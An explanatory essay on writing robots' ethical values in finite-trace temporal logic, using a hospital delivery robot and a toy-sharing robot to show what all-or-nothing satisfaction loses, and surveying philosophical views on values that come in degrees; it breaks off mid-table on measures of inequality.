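# Expressing ethical values that come in degrees in temporal logics for robots

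## How can a robot's ethical values be written in temporal logic?

Ethical planning is the area of artificial intelligence and robotics in which machines choose actions partly by ethical standards. An ordinary planner takes a description of the world, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. An ethical planner also takes a set of values, such as avoiding harm or sharing fairly, and compares candidate sequences by how well they satisfy those values. A designer can write these values in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. The designer can state that something must never happen, must happen at some point, or must continue until something else happens.

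A formula of ordinary temporal logic is either true or false of a given course of events. Many ethical values seem to fit this badly because they come in degrees. For example, a delivery can be slightly or very late, and a division of goods can be nearly equal. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) proposes a planner for robots in which every value is a true-or-false formula, and lists the planner's handling of values that come in degrees as a limitation.

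### A robot, a corridor and an air-horn

The paper's example is a robot that carries blood around a hospital, mostly between storage areas and sometimes to surgeries. Someone is standing in its way. The robot can ask the person to move and wait, or drive them off with a loud air horn. Once the way is clear, it can continue to its destination.

The planner describes this world with atomic facts, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment and have no inner structure. The six facts here are blocked, theatre (the robot is near an operating theatre), destination (it has arrived), delayed, annoyed and dangerous. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, so six facts allow 64 states. Delayed, annoyed and dangerous record what the robot has done. The 2022 planner's formulas mention only facts, not actions, so a value about using the horn has to refer to a fact that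 using the horn makes true.

For every action and every fact, the designer writes down one condition under which the action makes the fact true and another under which it makes the fact false. Grandi and colleagues call the whole collection an action theory. For the delivery robot it comes to very little:

| Action | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|
| ask | delayed | blocked |
| horn | annoyed; also dangerous, if near the theatre | blocked |
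| move | destination, if the way is not blocked | nothing |
| skip (do nothing) | nothing | nothing |

A fact stays as it was if an action does not affect it, or if both of the fact's conditions hold at once.

A plan is a finite sequence of actions. The robot knows its starting state and every action has a fixed effect, so each plan produces exactly one history, the finite sequence of states and actions that results from carrying it out. A plan of *k* actions gives *k* + 1 states, numbered from 0 to *k*. Suppose the robot starts out blocked and far from any theatre. The two plans of interest then produce these states:

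| Plan | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask, move | blocked | delayed | delayed, destination |
| horn, move | blocked | annoyed | annoyed, destination |

No action removes "delayed" or "annoyed", so each of them lasts to the end of the history once it has appeared.

### Formulas about histories

Linear temporal logic (LTL) goes back to Amir Pnueli's 1977 work on reasoning about computer programs, and its formulas describe infinite sequences of states. Because a robot's plan is finite, the planner uses LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences. The usual reference for LTLf is *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, a 2013 paper by De Giacomo and Vardi.

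A designer builds LTLf formulas from atomic facts with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "next" (X) and "until" (U). Whether a formula is true depends on the history and on a position *t* in it, where *k* is the last position:

- An atomic fact *p* is true at *t* if *p* belongs to state *t*.
- ¬φ is true at *t* if φ is not true there, and φ ∧ ψ is true at *t* if both parts are.
- Xφ is true at *t* if *t* is not the last position and φ is true at *t* + 1.
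- φ U ψ is true at *t* if ψ is true at some position *t′* between *t* and *k*, both included, and φ is true at every position from *t* up to but not including *t′*.

A formula is true of the whole history if it is true at position 0. For example, ¬annoyed U destination requires the robot to arrive without annoying anybody on the way. It is true of the history in which the robot asks, since the robot arrives at position 2 and "annoyed" is absent at positions 0 and 1. It is false of the history with the horn, since "annoyed" appears at position 1, before the robot arrives.

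*From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) gives the standard definitions, in which "eventually φ" (Fφ) is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" (Gφ) is short for "not eventually not φ". The planner papers misprint the second definition, giving Gφ as "not (true until φ)", which means that φ never holds. Taken literally, the robot's safety value G¬dangerous would then require every state to be dangerous. The worked example makes clear that the standard meaning was intended.

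In the last state of a finite history, "next" is false whatever formula follows it, because no next state exists. *LeanLTL* (2025) calls this operator strong next and contrasts it with weak next, which is true in the last state. The difference matters for one value that Grandi and colleagues mention, that in cold weather the robot should close external doors immediately after opening them. One could write this as G((cold ∧ open) → X¬open), where the arrow stands for "if … then". A plan whose last action opens a door in cold weather violates this formula, but would not if weak next replaced X. In a finite history, FGφ ("eventually always φ") is true exactly when φ holds in the last state, so a designer can use it for values about the final state.

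### Values that cannot all be satisfied

In this setting a value is anything the robot is meant to respect or promote, written as an LTLf formula. The delivery robot has two, never to do anything dangerous and never to annoy anybody. It also has two goals, to arrive and to arrive without delay. The goals are formulas of the same kind, and the two plans compare as follows when the robot is far from the theatre:

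| Formula | Ask, move | Horn, move |
|---|---|---|
| G¬dangerous | true | true |
| G¬annoyed | false at no point, so true | false |
| F destination | true | true |
| F(destination ∧ ¬delayed) | false | true |

For a set of formulas Σ and a plan π, the planner computes Sat(Σ, π), the subset of formulas in Σ that are true of the history that π produces. (The full notation also lists the starting state and the action theory.) This set is the planner's only information about the ethical quality of a plan. Satisfaction is all-or-nothing, meaning that a formula either belongs to the set or does not.

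Each of the two plans satisfies three of the four formulas, and no plan satisfies all four. To arrive, the robot must clear the way either by asking, which makes "delayed" true, or by using the horn, which makes "annoyed" true. Grandi and colleagues define a moral conflict as a set of values, a starting state and an action theory for which no plan satisfies every value. They use the term even when some of the values, like keeping doors shut, are hardly moral. This conflict comes from the starting state, since in an empty corridor the robot could move and satisfy everything. Other conflicts arise from every starting state because of what the available actions can do, and some come from the values alone, as when one value is Gφ and another is F¬φ.

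A robot in a moral conflict has to give up at least one of its values. The natural requirement, that it give up as few as possible, is too weak, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose a robot can satisfy "do not kill humans" or "do not leave the door open", but not both. Either way it gives up one value, so the two options are equally good by that standard.

### Putting the values in order

The authors represent a robot's ethical values as a value base, a list of sets of values (Ω₁, …, Ωₘ) ordered from most to least important. The planner compares plans lexicographically, starting with Ω₁ and using each later set only to break ties that remain. The authors credit this use of lower-priority sets as tie-breakers to the philosopher Isaac Levi's work on decisions under unresolved conflict.

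The paper defines two ways to compare plans within a level. Under the inclusion order, which it calls "qualitative", one plan is better than another at a level if it satisfies every value there that the other satisfies and at least one more. Formally, π₂ is strictly better than π₁ if there is a level *n* at which Sat(Ωₙ, π₁) is a proper subset of Sat(Ωₙ, π₂), and the two plans satisfy exactly the same values at every level above *n*. Under the counting order, which it calls "quantitative", the plan that satisfies more values at the level is better. The name "quantitative" is a little misleading, since the order counts satisfied formulas and does not measure how well a plan satisfies any of them.

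The two orders can disagree, for example when the designer puts G¬annoyed and both goals into a single level. The horn plan satisfies the two goals, while doing nothing satisfies only G¬annoyed. Counting therefore favours the horn plan by two to one, but under inclusion the plans are incomparable because neither set of satisfied values contains the other. Incomparability also ends the comparison without considering lower levels, whereas a tie in the count leads to a comparison at the next level. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023), a follow-up, extends the planner to several agents, using the example of a robot sharing toys between two children. It notes that incomparability is not always desirable but can be useful in ethical dilemmas.

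The morality level, μ, sets where the robot's own goals go in the order of values. It is a whole number from 1 to *m* + 1. The planner inserts the goals at that position and moves everything from there onwards down by one, so a low morality level puts the goals early in the order. The authors also call this number the "degree of morality", but it does not measure the degree to which a value is satisfied.

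The delivery robot has safety at level 1 and not annoying people at level 2, so μ can be 1, 2 or 3:

| Morality level | Order of priority | Choice far from the theatre | Choice near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safety, no annoyance, goals | ask | ask |
| 2 | safety, goals, no annoyance | horn | ask |
| 1 | goals, safety, no annoyance | horn | horn |

At morality level 3, far from the theatre, both plans are safe, so they are compared on annoyance. Asking is preferred, even though the robot will be late. At morality level 2, which might stand for an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, the goals come directly after safety and before annoyance. The horn is then preferred because it satisfies both goals, while asking satisfies only one. Near the theatre, the horn makes "dangerous" true, so the plan with the horn loses on safety, which is compared first, however urgent the delivery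 is. That protection disappears at morality level 1, which is why Grandi and colleagues say that this robot's morality level should stay at 2 or 3. The inclusion order and the counting order agree on every choice in the table.

### Why this logic, and why strict priorities?

The case for temporal logic is that robots act in a changing world and many ethical principles concern what happens over time. Earlier logics for ethical reasoning mostly lacked a way to express this. The paper describes a 2016 system by Dennis and colleagues as especially close to its own. That system ranks values in a comparable way, but it writes them in propositional logic, which has no temporal operators, and ties their violation to particular actions. The door rule for cold weather is awkward to state in such a system, because whether opening a door is acceptable depends on what happens next. Temporal logic formulas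 are also compact, so the delivery robot's designer can write four short lines instead of ranking every possible history by hand.

Strict priorities are a more contestable choice. A popular alternative is to give each value a numerical weight and add up the weights of the values that a plan satisfies. If safety weighs 10 and each point of politeness weighs 1, then eleven points of politeness outweigh safety. Grandi and colleagues say in the follow-up that they avoided weights because they wanted a guarantee that many lesser values could not override the most important ones. The lexicographic order gives that guarantee between levels but not within one, where under the counting order two small values can still override a large one. The choice of plan therefore depends heavily on how the designer sorts values into levels. The planner can also always identify the level that decided between two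 plans, which makes a choice easier to explain.

### What the comparison costs

Grandi and colleagues prove that comparing two given plans under the inclusion order takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The procedure in their proof starts from the first state and applies the action theory once per action to get each plan's history. It then checks every formula on each history, working from the formula's smallest parts up, and compares the sets of satisfied formulas level by level.

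Checking that no better plan exists is much harder, because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With four actions, the delivery robot has 16 plans of two steps and about a trillion plans of twenty. The paper proves that this problem is PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long the computation takes. It is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in PSPACE can also be translated into it efficiently, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The hardness proof takes a known PSPACE-complete problem from classical planning, whether some plan of at most *k* steps reaches a goal, and translates it by making the goal the robot's only value. Detecting a moral conflict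 is also PSPACE-complete.

The result allows the limit *k* to be enormous compared with the description of the problem. If plans have to be short, the search for a better plan is in the class NP, because the fast comparison can confirm a guessed plan. NP is thought to be easier than PSPACE in the worst case, though still hard. Limiting length has a similar effect in LTLf itself. According to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), deciding whether any history satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete in general and NP-complete for histories of bounded length.

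Classical planning is already PSPACE-complete, so adding ethical values does not move the problem into a harder worst-case complexity class. This result is theoretical, and the authors had not yet implemented the planner. They list testing it in simple robotics scenarios as future work, and they concede that in practice a robot may often be unable to guarantee that no other plan is better than the one it found.

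### The limitation, in the authors' words

According to the paper's conclusion, the system assumes a single agent, a known and otherwise static environment, and instantaneous actions whose effects are certain and which are carried out one at a time. The conclusion also describes the system as "less able to express values that tend to be satisfied by degree" than values that a plan satisfies completely or not at all. The short workshop version that Grandi and colleagues presented in July 2022 contains the same sentence. Neither version explains this limitation further or proposes a remedy. Both describe future work on other topics, including several agents, incomplete information and faster algorithms.

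The delivery robot suggests why "less able" is more accurate than "unable". Each of its two goals, arriving and arriving without delay, is a formula that is either true or false, but together they sort deliveries into three grades: on time, late, and never. However, the planner cannot distinguish a one-minute delay from an hour's delay, since both make the same fact true.

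## What is lost when a value is either satisfied or violated?

The most obvious fault of all-or-nothing satisfaction is that it treats short and long delays alike. Changing the number of toys in the toy-sharing example from the 2023 follow-up reveals several others.

### Sharing toys between two children

In the example, a childcare robot looks after two children, Adam and Beth. Facts record who has each toy, and each action moves one toy from one of the three to another. Formulas in the follow-up can also mention actions, so a value can forbid an action directly. Grandi and colleagues use three levels of values, from most to least important:

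- **Subsistence:** each child has at least one toy at the end. This takes two formulas, FG AtLeast(toys, Adam, 1) and the same for Beth.
- **Property:** nobody ever takes a toy from someone else, though anyone may give away their own. The formula starts with G and rules out every action that moves a toy out of another's hands.
- **Equality:** both children have the same number of toys at the end, written FG EqShare(toys, {Adam, Beth}).

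LTLf has no numbers, so these formulas express counts by listing cases. With five toys, "Adam has at least two" is a disjunction of ten parts, one for each pair he might have. EqShare is true if, for some number *n*, each child has at least *n* toys but not at least *n* + 1. *n* can be zero, so two children with no toys have equal shares.

If the robot starts with two toys, it can give one to each child and satisfy every value. With only one toy, it cannot satisfy both subsistence values, and giving the toy to either child violates equality. Because subsistence ranks above equality, the best plan is still to give the toy to one of them. If the ranking is swapped, the best plan is for the robot to keep the toy, which satisfies equality but leaves both children with nothing.

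### Five toys

The published cases have one or two toys. Consider a variation that is not in the paper, in which the robot starts with five toys and the designer adds a value, ranked just above equality, that is satisfied if the robot has no toys at the end. Property is satisfied in all the main outcomes, because the robot gives away only its own toys.

| Children's toys | Kept by robot | Subsistence | Robot holds no toy | Equality |
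|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0 | both true | true | false |
| 4–1 | 0 | both true | true | false |
| 5–0 | 0 | one true | true | false |
| 2–2 | 1 | both true | false | true |
| 1–1 | 3 | both true | false | true |

The added value favours handing over all five toys, which cannot be split equally. A 5–0 split ranks lower than the others because one child gets nothing. The 3–2 and 4–1 splits satisfy the same formulas, so the inclusion order and the counting order both rank them as equally good. Five different toys can be divided 3–2 in 20 ways and 4–1 in ten ways, so a robot that chose at random among these 30 best outcomes would give one child four toys a third of the time. With 101 toys, both orders would rank a 51–50 split no higher than a 100–1 split.

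Changing the order of priority does not help, because the planner compares plans only by which formulas they satisfy, and these two splits satisfy the same ones. In general, *n* formulas divide all possible histories into at most 2ⁿ classes, and histories in the same class tie. A designer can make the classes finer by writing more formulas, but this makes the specification longer.

Ties also make good plans harder to find. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) consider the true-or-false semantics of LTL less suitable for planning a vehicle's motion, because optimisation algorithms often need a measure of satisfaction to guide them. For example, an algorithm that started from a 99–1 split of 100 toys and evened it out one toy at a time would register no improvement until it reached 50–50.

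### Equality by giving less

Without the added value, the planner ranks giving each child two toys and keeping the fifth above a 3–2 split, because 2–2 satisfies every remaining value and 3–2 violates equality. Yet under 2–2 one child has one toy fewer than under 3–2, and nobody has more. A 1–1 split also satisfies every remaining value, so it ties with 2–2 and beats 3–2, even though both children get fewer toys than under 3–2.

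Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin traces the name "levelling down objection" to a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit. The objection is to the view that inequality is bad in itself. Lang explains in *Levelling down revisited* that, on this view, the badness of inequality seems to disappear however equality comes about, including by levelling down. Philosophers dispute whether this refutes the view, and *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* defends egalitarianism against the objection.

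The planner's ranking is more extreme than many egalitarians would defend. According to Parfit (2012), moderate egalitarians believe that levelling down always makes the outcome worse all things considered, but the planner ranks the levelled-down outcome higher overall because nothing in its value base rewards giving a child more than one toy.

Withholding the fifth toy is not absurd, however. *The Dilemma of Dividing Five Candies Between Two Children* (2024), co-written by Shoham Choshen-Hillel, describes an experiment with children aged six to eight. Two other children already had two erasers each, and the participants could give a fifth to one of them or throw it away. More than 90% of participants in the United States and Israel threw it away, as did about 70% in China. This tendency depends on the circumstances. In *Factors of children's allocation behavior*, for example, children wasted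 resources to reach equality in only 20.7% of cases. In further tests in the eraser study, participants were less willing to throw away more expensive items, although about half still discarded money or smartphones. The size of the loss therefore mattered to them, whereas the planner treats withholding three toys the same as withholding one.

All-or-nothing satisfaction is only part of the cause here, because a graded measure of equality would also rank 2–2 above 3–2. To avoid levelling down, the robot needs a value that increases with the number of toys the children receive, and some way to weigh a small loss of equality against a gain in toys. The value "the robot holds no toy" is a poor substitute wherever the designer ranks it. If it ranks above equality, it leads to the tie between 3–2 and 4–1. If it ranks below equality, the robot still keeps a toy. If the two values share a level,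 the counting order ranks every outcome in the table equally except 5–0.

### A second blast of the horn

The delivery robot's value of never annoying anybody, G¬annoyed, becomes false as soon as "annoyed" is true in one state. A plan that uses the horn has then lost this value for good, and nothing later in the plan can make the violation worse. Compare two plans for a robot that starts out blocked and far from the theatre, a comparison that the papers do not make:

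| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| horn, move | annoyed | annoyed, destination | – |
| horn, horn, move | annoyed | annoyed | annoyed, destination |

Both plans are safe, both annoy someone, and both arrive without making "delayed" true. They therefore tie at every morality level, and a plan with ten blasts would likewise tie with a plan with one.

This is partly because no action in the example makes "annoyed" false again. But the problem would remain even if the annoyance wore off, since "never annoyed" is false of any history with a single annoyed state, however many calm states follow. If the hospital treats a whole shift as one history, one blast at eight in the morning removes the only reason this value gave the robot to stay quiet for the rest of the day. The property value in the toy example has the same weakness, because after the robot has taken one toy from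 a child, taking the others makes no difference at that level.

Some other systems do count repeated violations. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that the 2016 system by Dennis and colleagues can track them. In robot motion planning, *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) compares paths by their "level of unsafety". *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes this quantity as a combination of the time a robot spends in unsafe states and the number of unsafe transitions it makes.

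### Cliffs

When a value is either satisfied or violated, a very small change in the world can change the verdict on a plan. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the example of an office robot that has to visit the kitchen regularly, recharge, avoid one kind of floor and always stay within wifi range. One of its two possible routes fails the whole specification because the robot goes out of range "for a little while", and a route that was never in range would get the same verdict.

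The delivery robot has a boundary of this kind around the operating theatre. "Theatre" is either true or false, so somebody has to decide how close the robot must be for it to be true. Suppose they choose 20 metres. At morality level 2, which puts the goals directly after safety, the robot uses its horn at 20.1 metres and asks politely at 19.9. The danger to a patient is presumably almost the same at both distances, and a small error in the robot's estimate of its position could change its choice.

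Dividing toys between two children creates an abrupt cutoff even though nothing is measured. If all 100 toys must be handed out, only plans that give each child 50 satisfy every value. With 101 toys, an equal split is impossible, so the planner has no preference between 51–50 and 100–1.

Strict priorities make these sharp thresholds matter more, because the slightest breach of an important value outweighs the worst breach of a lesser one. Sounding the horn at 19.9 metres fully violates the robot's most important value, so the planner ranks asking higher, even if the person takes an hour to move and surgeons are waiting for the blood. If the person is wearing headphones and asking does not work, the planner at morality level 3, where avoiding annoyance takes priority over the goals, ranks doing nothing above one short blast, so the blood never arrives.

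The priority order is partly responsible for this. But a designer can want safety to outrank any amount of politeness and still think a barely measurable risk should not outweigh a failed delivery. When every value has only two grades, the planner cannot treat such a risk differently from a serious one.

### Ideals that no plan can meet

A moral conflict occurs when no plan satisfies every value. If values can only be satisfied or violated, how often this happens depends heavily on how demanding the formulas are. For example, a robot that has to hand out every toy cannot give two children equal shares of an odd number of toys. With ten children, it can give equal shares only when the number of toys is a multiple of ten.

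Conflict becomes even more common when a robot has several demanding values. If a robot could fully satisfy each of ten values in 90% of situations, and these chances were independent, it could satisfy all ten together in at most about 35% of situations. Ordinary traffic rules already conflict. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle and has to choose between staying in its lane and making progress.

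Ideals such as never annoying anybody or treating everyone equally are probably out of reach on most days in a busy hospital. A robot with such values would be in moral conflict nearly all the time, so the term would no longer distinguish serious dilemmas from routine situations. And when every available plan violates a value, that value gives the robot no basis for choosing between them, so a robot that cannot avoid annoying someone has no reason to annoy fewer people.

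The designer can write a less demanding formula instead. Grandi and colleagues mention the value "greenhouse gas emissions are reduced" in their introduction. If this is a true-or-false formula, a reduction of one gram fully satisfies it, and a reduction of a tonne does no better. A threshold between the two would be more sensible, but a plan would still gain nothing by getting closer to the threshold without reaching it, or by going beyond it.

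### Where a yes or no works well

Some values naturally fit a true-or-false form. For example, the robot either took a toy from Adam or did not, and a designer may want to forbid taking the toy under any circumstances. Some philosophers defend absolute prohibitions on principle, but all-or-nothing values also have practical advantages, whether or not those philosophers are right.

A specification that treats a value as either satisfied or violated gives a clear verdict. A hospital can check the log to see whether the robot ever used its horn near the operating theatre, and get a yes or a no. If the answer were a safety score of 0.93, someone would still have to draw a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable scores.

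Values that are either satisfied or violated also prevent the robot from trading away small amounts of something important. If safety came in degrees and the planner added up weighted scores for safety and speed, it could accept slightly less safety on each delivery in return for a faster journey. Over a thousand deliveries, these concessions could add up to a serious risk. With G¬dangerous alone at the top level, no gain in speed can justify even one breach, so long as some plan avoids it. This protection ends after the first breach because the formula is already violated and further breaches make no difference to it, as with a second blast of the horn.

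LTL also makes verification easier. Tumova and colleagues report that verification and synthesis (automatically constructing a plan or controller that satisfies a formula) are generally decidable for LTL, meaning some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Both are generally undecidable for signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that describes continuously changing measurements and can also express by how much a robot meets a requirement. Tumova and colleagues attribute this difference to signal temporal logic's continuous semantics, so their comparison is not evidence that degrees would make verification undecidable for a planner whose histories are finite sequences of discrete states.

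## Which ethical values come in degrees, and in what sense?

When Grandi and colleagues refer to values that are satisfied by degree, the degree could depend on the amount of something at stake, how often a robot breaches the value, how long a breach lasts, whether a vague word applies, how important the value is, or how likely a breach is. These possibilities need different solutions, and a value's importance and the probability of a breach are not degrees of satisfaction.

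### Amount, frequency and duration

Many values concern an amount of something, such as harm, inequality or lost privacy. A hospital robot that films one patient in a corridor takes away less privacy than one that films twenty patients in bed, but the formula "never film a patient" is false in both cases. Breaches also differ in frequency, which is the number of times a robot breaches a value. Frequency often rises with the amount of harm, but ten short blasts of a horn could disturb fewer people than one long blast outside a ward. Breaches can differ in duration too, which covers both how long a breach lasts and how late a result arrives, as when blood reaches a surgeon a minute or an hour late.

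All-or-nothing formulas lose all of these differences, though not always for the same reason. The history includes the number of toys each child has at the end, and the planner loses this information only when it checks the formula for equal shares. In the delivery example, the designer represented delays with the single fact "delayed", so the history doesn't include their length and even a graded formula can't recover it.

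### Vague words

A designer might require a robot to stop whenever someone nearby is distressed. Some people are clearly distressed and others are clearly calm, but for people in between, no further facts about their voice, face or heart rate would settle whether "distressed" applies. This vagueness is different from amount, since the number of toys a child has can vary without any doubt about what "three toys" means.

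The standard for a vague word also shifts with context. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), the philosopher Alastair Norcross gives the example of Steve Nash, who at six feet three inches is tall for a Canadian man but not for a professional basketball player. Similarly, crying that would suggest serious distress in an adult might be ordinary in a toddler at bedtime.

In LTLf, "distressed" needs a cut-off, as "theatre" did, so a person just above it counts the same as a person in agony. Philosophers disagree about whether borderline statements are partly true, so borderline cases alone do not prove that a robot needs degrees of truth.

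### Why importance and probability are different matters

The importance of a value is separate from the degree to which a plan satisfies it. Hurka (2019) gives two examples in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*. A promise to have lunch with someone is a minor matter, but a person can keep it completely. Rescuing ten people from drowning is a major one, and a person can do it in part by rescuing six. The planner already represents importance through its priority levels, so a designer can make safety matter more than politeness without using graded satisfaction.

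Probability is also separate from degree. A robot with a 3% chance of hitting a patient will usually not hit the patient at all and will occasionally collide fully, rather than hitting the patient to a degree of 3%. The 2022 planner does not represent such chances, but a planner could do so and keep all-or-nothing formulas by calculating how likely each formula is to be true.

Such a planner would still go wrong in a case devised by the philosopher Frank Jackson and retold by Hurka. A doctor can choose among three treatments. One of the first two would cure the patient completely and the other would kill, but the doctor does not know which is which. The third is safe and would cure the patient almost completely, so the doctor should clearly choose it. Yet if the only value is the formula "the patient is completely cured", each risky treatment has a 50% chance of satisfying it and the safe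 treatment has none. If a complete cure instead counts as 1, an almost complete cure as 0.9 and death as 0, the safe treatment scores 0.9 and each risky one averages 0.5. The planner needs numbers for both how good each result is and how likely it is.

### Acts that are only better or worse

Consequentialists judge acts by their consequences, and most have held that an act is right if it produces at least as much good as any alternative, and wrong otherwise. *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (Norcross 2006) argues that they should only rank acts as better or worse than one another, and say by how much. This view, scalar consequentialism, does without right and wrong at the basic level of moral theory, rather than treating them as matters of degree.

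He argues mainly from an example in which people ought to give 10% of their income to charity. Smith is hesitating between 9% and 10%, Jones between 11% and 12%, and the extra 1% is $5,000 for each of them. Only Smith would do wrong by giving the smaller amount. But the extra $5,000 would do as much good from either of them, so a utilitarian has no more reason to persuade Smith to give it than to persuade Jones.

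If crossing the line mattered in itself, it would have to outweigh at least a small difference in the good done. With the line at $10,000 for both Smith and Jones, it would then be more important to persuade Smith to give $10,000 instead of $9,000 than to persuade Jones to give $9,000 instead of $7,999, even though persuading Jones would raise a dollar more. Norcross thinks no utilitarian would accept this.

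The main reply is that a ranking of acts can coexist with a line between right and wrong. Shelly Kagan, whose criticism Norcross quotes, points out that the example concerns what matters to the person doing the persuading, and Smith might still have reason to care about doing right. Norcross answers with a case about a person's own acts. A utilitarian wakes with a hangover and remembers that a friend improved one of yesterday's two decisions, but not which. One improvement would have added 10 units of happiness and led to the best available act, while the other would have added 11 but led only to the second best. The utilitarian should hope for the 11-unit improvement, even though it would mean that neither of yesterday's acts was right.

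Kagan also argues that calling an act required is informative even if it adds no new reason, because it means the existing reasons settle what to do. Norcross denies that "required" refers to any single property, since its standard changes from one conversation to another. In *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, Lawlor (2009) rejects the claim that any threshold must be arbitrary.

Mason (2025), in *Degrees and Demands*, agrees with Norcross that a sharp cut-off is arbitrary, but denies that morality therefore makes no demands, since demands can themselves vary in force. A parent who tells a child to do tonight's homework is making a real demand, but a weaker one than an order never to accept friend requests from strangers online. Norcross (2020), in *Morality by degrees*, does allow that commands may be useful in practice, because many people find them easier to follow than reasons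 of varying strength.

Norcross addresses only people already drawn to consequentialism, and he concedes that killing an innocent person, lying and keeping a promise are not usually matters of degree. His argument is therefore most relevant to values like cutting emissions, where cutting a little more is a little better. It is a much weaker objection to a formula that forbids a robot to take a child's toy.

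### Duties of different strengths

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross held that several duties can bear on the same act. He called them prima facie duties, which a person should fulfil unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. Examples are keeping promises, making amends for past wrongs and not harming others. In his view, whether an act is right depends on the balance of the duties for and against it.

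Ross's view fits ordinary conflicts well. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help accident victims does the right thing, but the promise still counted for something, and they should make it up to the friend. The usual objection is that Ross gives no general rule for weighing duties. He leaves this to judgement in each case, which doesn't much help someone programming a robot.

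Hurka, building on Ross, concedes that an act is simply wrong or not wrong, but argues that one wrong act can be more seriously wrong than another and call for more guilt, blame or punishment. Murder, for example, is more seriously wrong than breaking a promise to have lunch. Gustafsson (2016), in *Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better*, gives a numerical example. If three acts have consequences worth 100, 99 and 0, choosing the act worth 0 seems more wrong than choosing the one worth 99.

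It is less clear how to measure seriousness. One option is to consider only the strength of the duty violated. Another, which Hurka calls the gap view, is to subtract the strength of any duty the act fulfilled. If someone ought to save ten people and saves only six so as not to miss the start of a television show, the first measure makes this as serious as saving nobody. On the gap view it is less serious because they saved six, so Hurka prefers that view for duties to do good.

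Hurka is less willing to apply the gap view to duties such as not killing. Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty others, and a doctor kills one person to save five. Judged by the violated duty alone, this is as serious as failing to save twenty people. On the gap view, it is as serious as failing to save fifteen. Hurka suggests combining the two, which with equal weights gives seventeen and a half. He admits that others may not share his intuitions and that using the gap view everywhere is defensible. His argument gives a designer good reason to treat some breaches as worse than others, but no settled scale for doing so.

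### When a small breach is still a breach

Absolutists hold that some acts are wrong whatever else is at stake. The best argument for this view appeals to respect for individuals. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treats rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, not as goals to promote. If a right could be breached whenever that would benefit enough other people, it would offer little protection, and everyone else could use its holder as a resource. On such a view, a robot violates a patient's right whether it secretly reads one line of the patient's diary or all of it. An absolutist can agree that reading the whole diary does more harm, but denies that this makes reading only one line permissible.

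Critics reply that absolute rules make it too hard to distinguish between wrongs. According to Hurka, a person either violates Kant's ban on treating people merely as means or does not, so a lying promise to have lunch would be as seriously wrong as murder. The philosopher Alan Donagan defended rules with built-in exceptions, such as a ban on killing an innocent person except to save at least twenty lives. Expressing such a rule in LTLf would only take a longer formula. But Hurka objects that a doctor who kills one person to save five would then break the rule as badly as one who kills one to save two.

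Absolute rules also have difficulty with probability. Almost every movement a robot makes carries some chance of hurting someone, so a ban on any risk of injury would rule out almost every movement. The designer therefore has to decide what chance of injury is acceptable. This threshold measures risk, so a rule can include it whether or not injury itself comes in degrees.

### Does graded rightness follow from graded values?

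Hurka's comparison with height shows that an all-or-nothing condition can be met by a larger or smaller margin. Although height comes in degrees, a person is either over six feet tall or not. But someone who is six feet ten is further over six feet than someone who is six feet one. Similarly, the robot is either inside the 20-metre limit around the operating theatre or not, but how far inside is a matter of degree.

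Traditional consequentialism has the same structure. As Norcross notes, the good that an act does comes in degrees, but being at least as good as every alternative does not. He therefore needs the charity example to argue that the line between right and wrong is unimportant. *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way* (Sinhababu, 2018) does hold that rightness and wrongness vary on a continuous scale, but supports this with its own examples.

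Some violations can be more serious than others even when each duty is either met or broken. Murder and breaking a promise to have lunch are both complete breaches of a duty, but murder is far worse. A designer can measure how close a robot comes to people and still forbid it to come within two metres. A designer who writes a true-or-false formula can also hold that some violations of it are worse than others.

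### How unequal is a division?

People who agree that a value comes in degrees may still disagree about how to measure them. If two children share a fixed number of toys, the obvious measure of inequality is the difference between how many each child has. But when the total number of toys changes, the difference and the ratio can give opposite rankings. A 2–1 split is more equal than a 12–10 split by difference, but less equal by ratio, because the child with fewer toys has half as many as the other in the first split and five-sixths as many in the second.

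With more children, measures can rank divisions differently even when the total stays the same. In *Inequality* (1993), Temkin starts from the complaints that worse-off people could make. A person might compare themselves with the average, the best-off person, or everyone who is better off. One can then judge the division as a whole by the largest complaint, the sum of all complaints, or a sum that gives extra weight to larger ones.

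Suppose the robot divides twelve toys among four children. In division A one child gets nothing and the others get four each. In division B three children get two each and the fourth gets six. The average is three toys in both. The size of a child's complaint is the number of toys by which the child falls short:

| Comparison with | Largest complaint, A | Largest complaint, B | Sum, A | Sum, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
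| the average | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| the best-off child | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| every better-off child, added up | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

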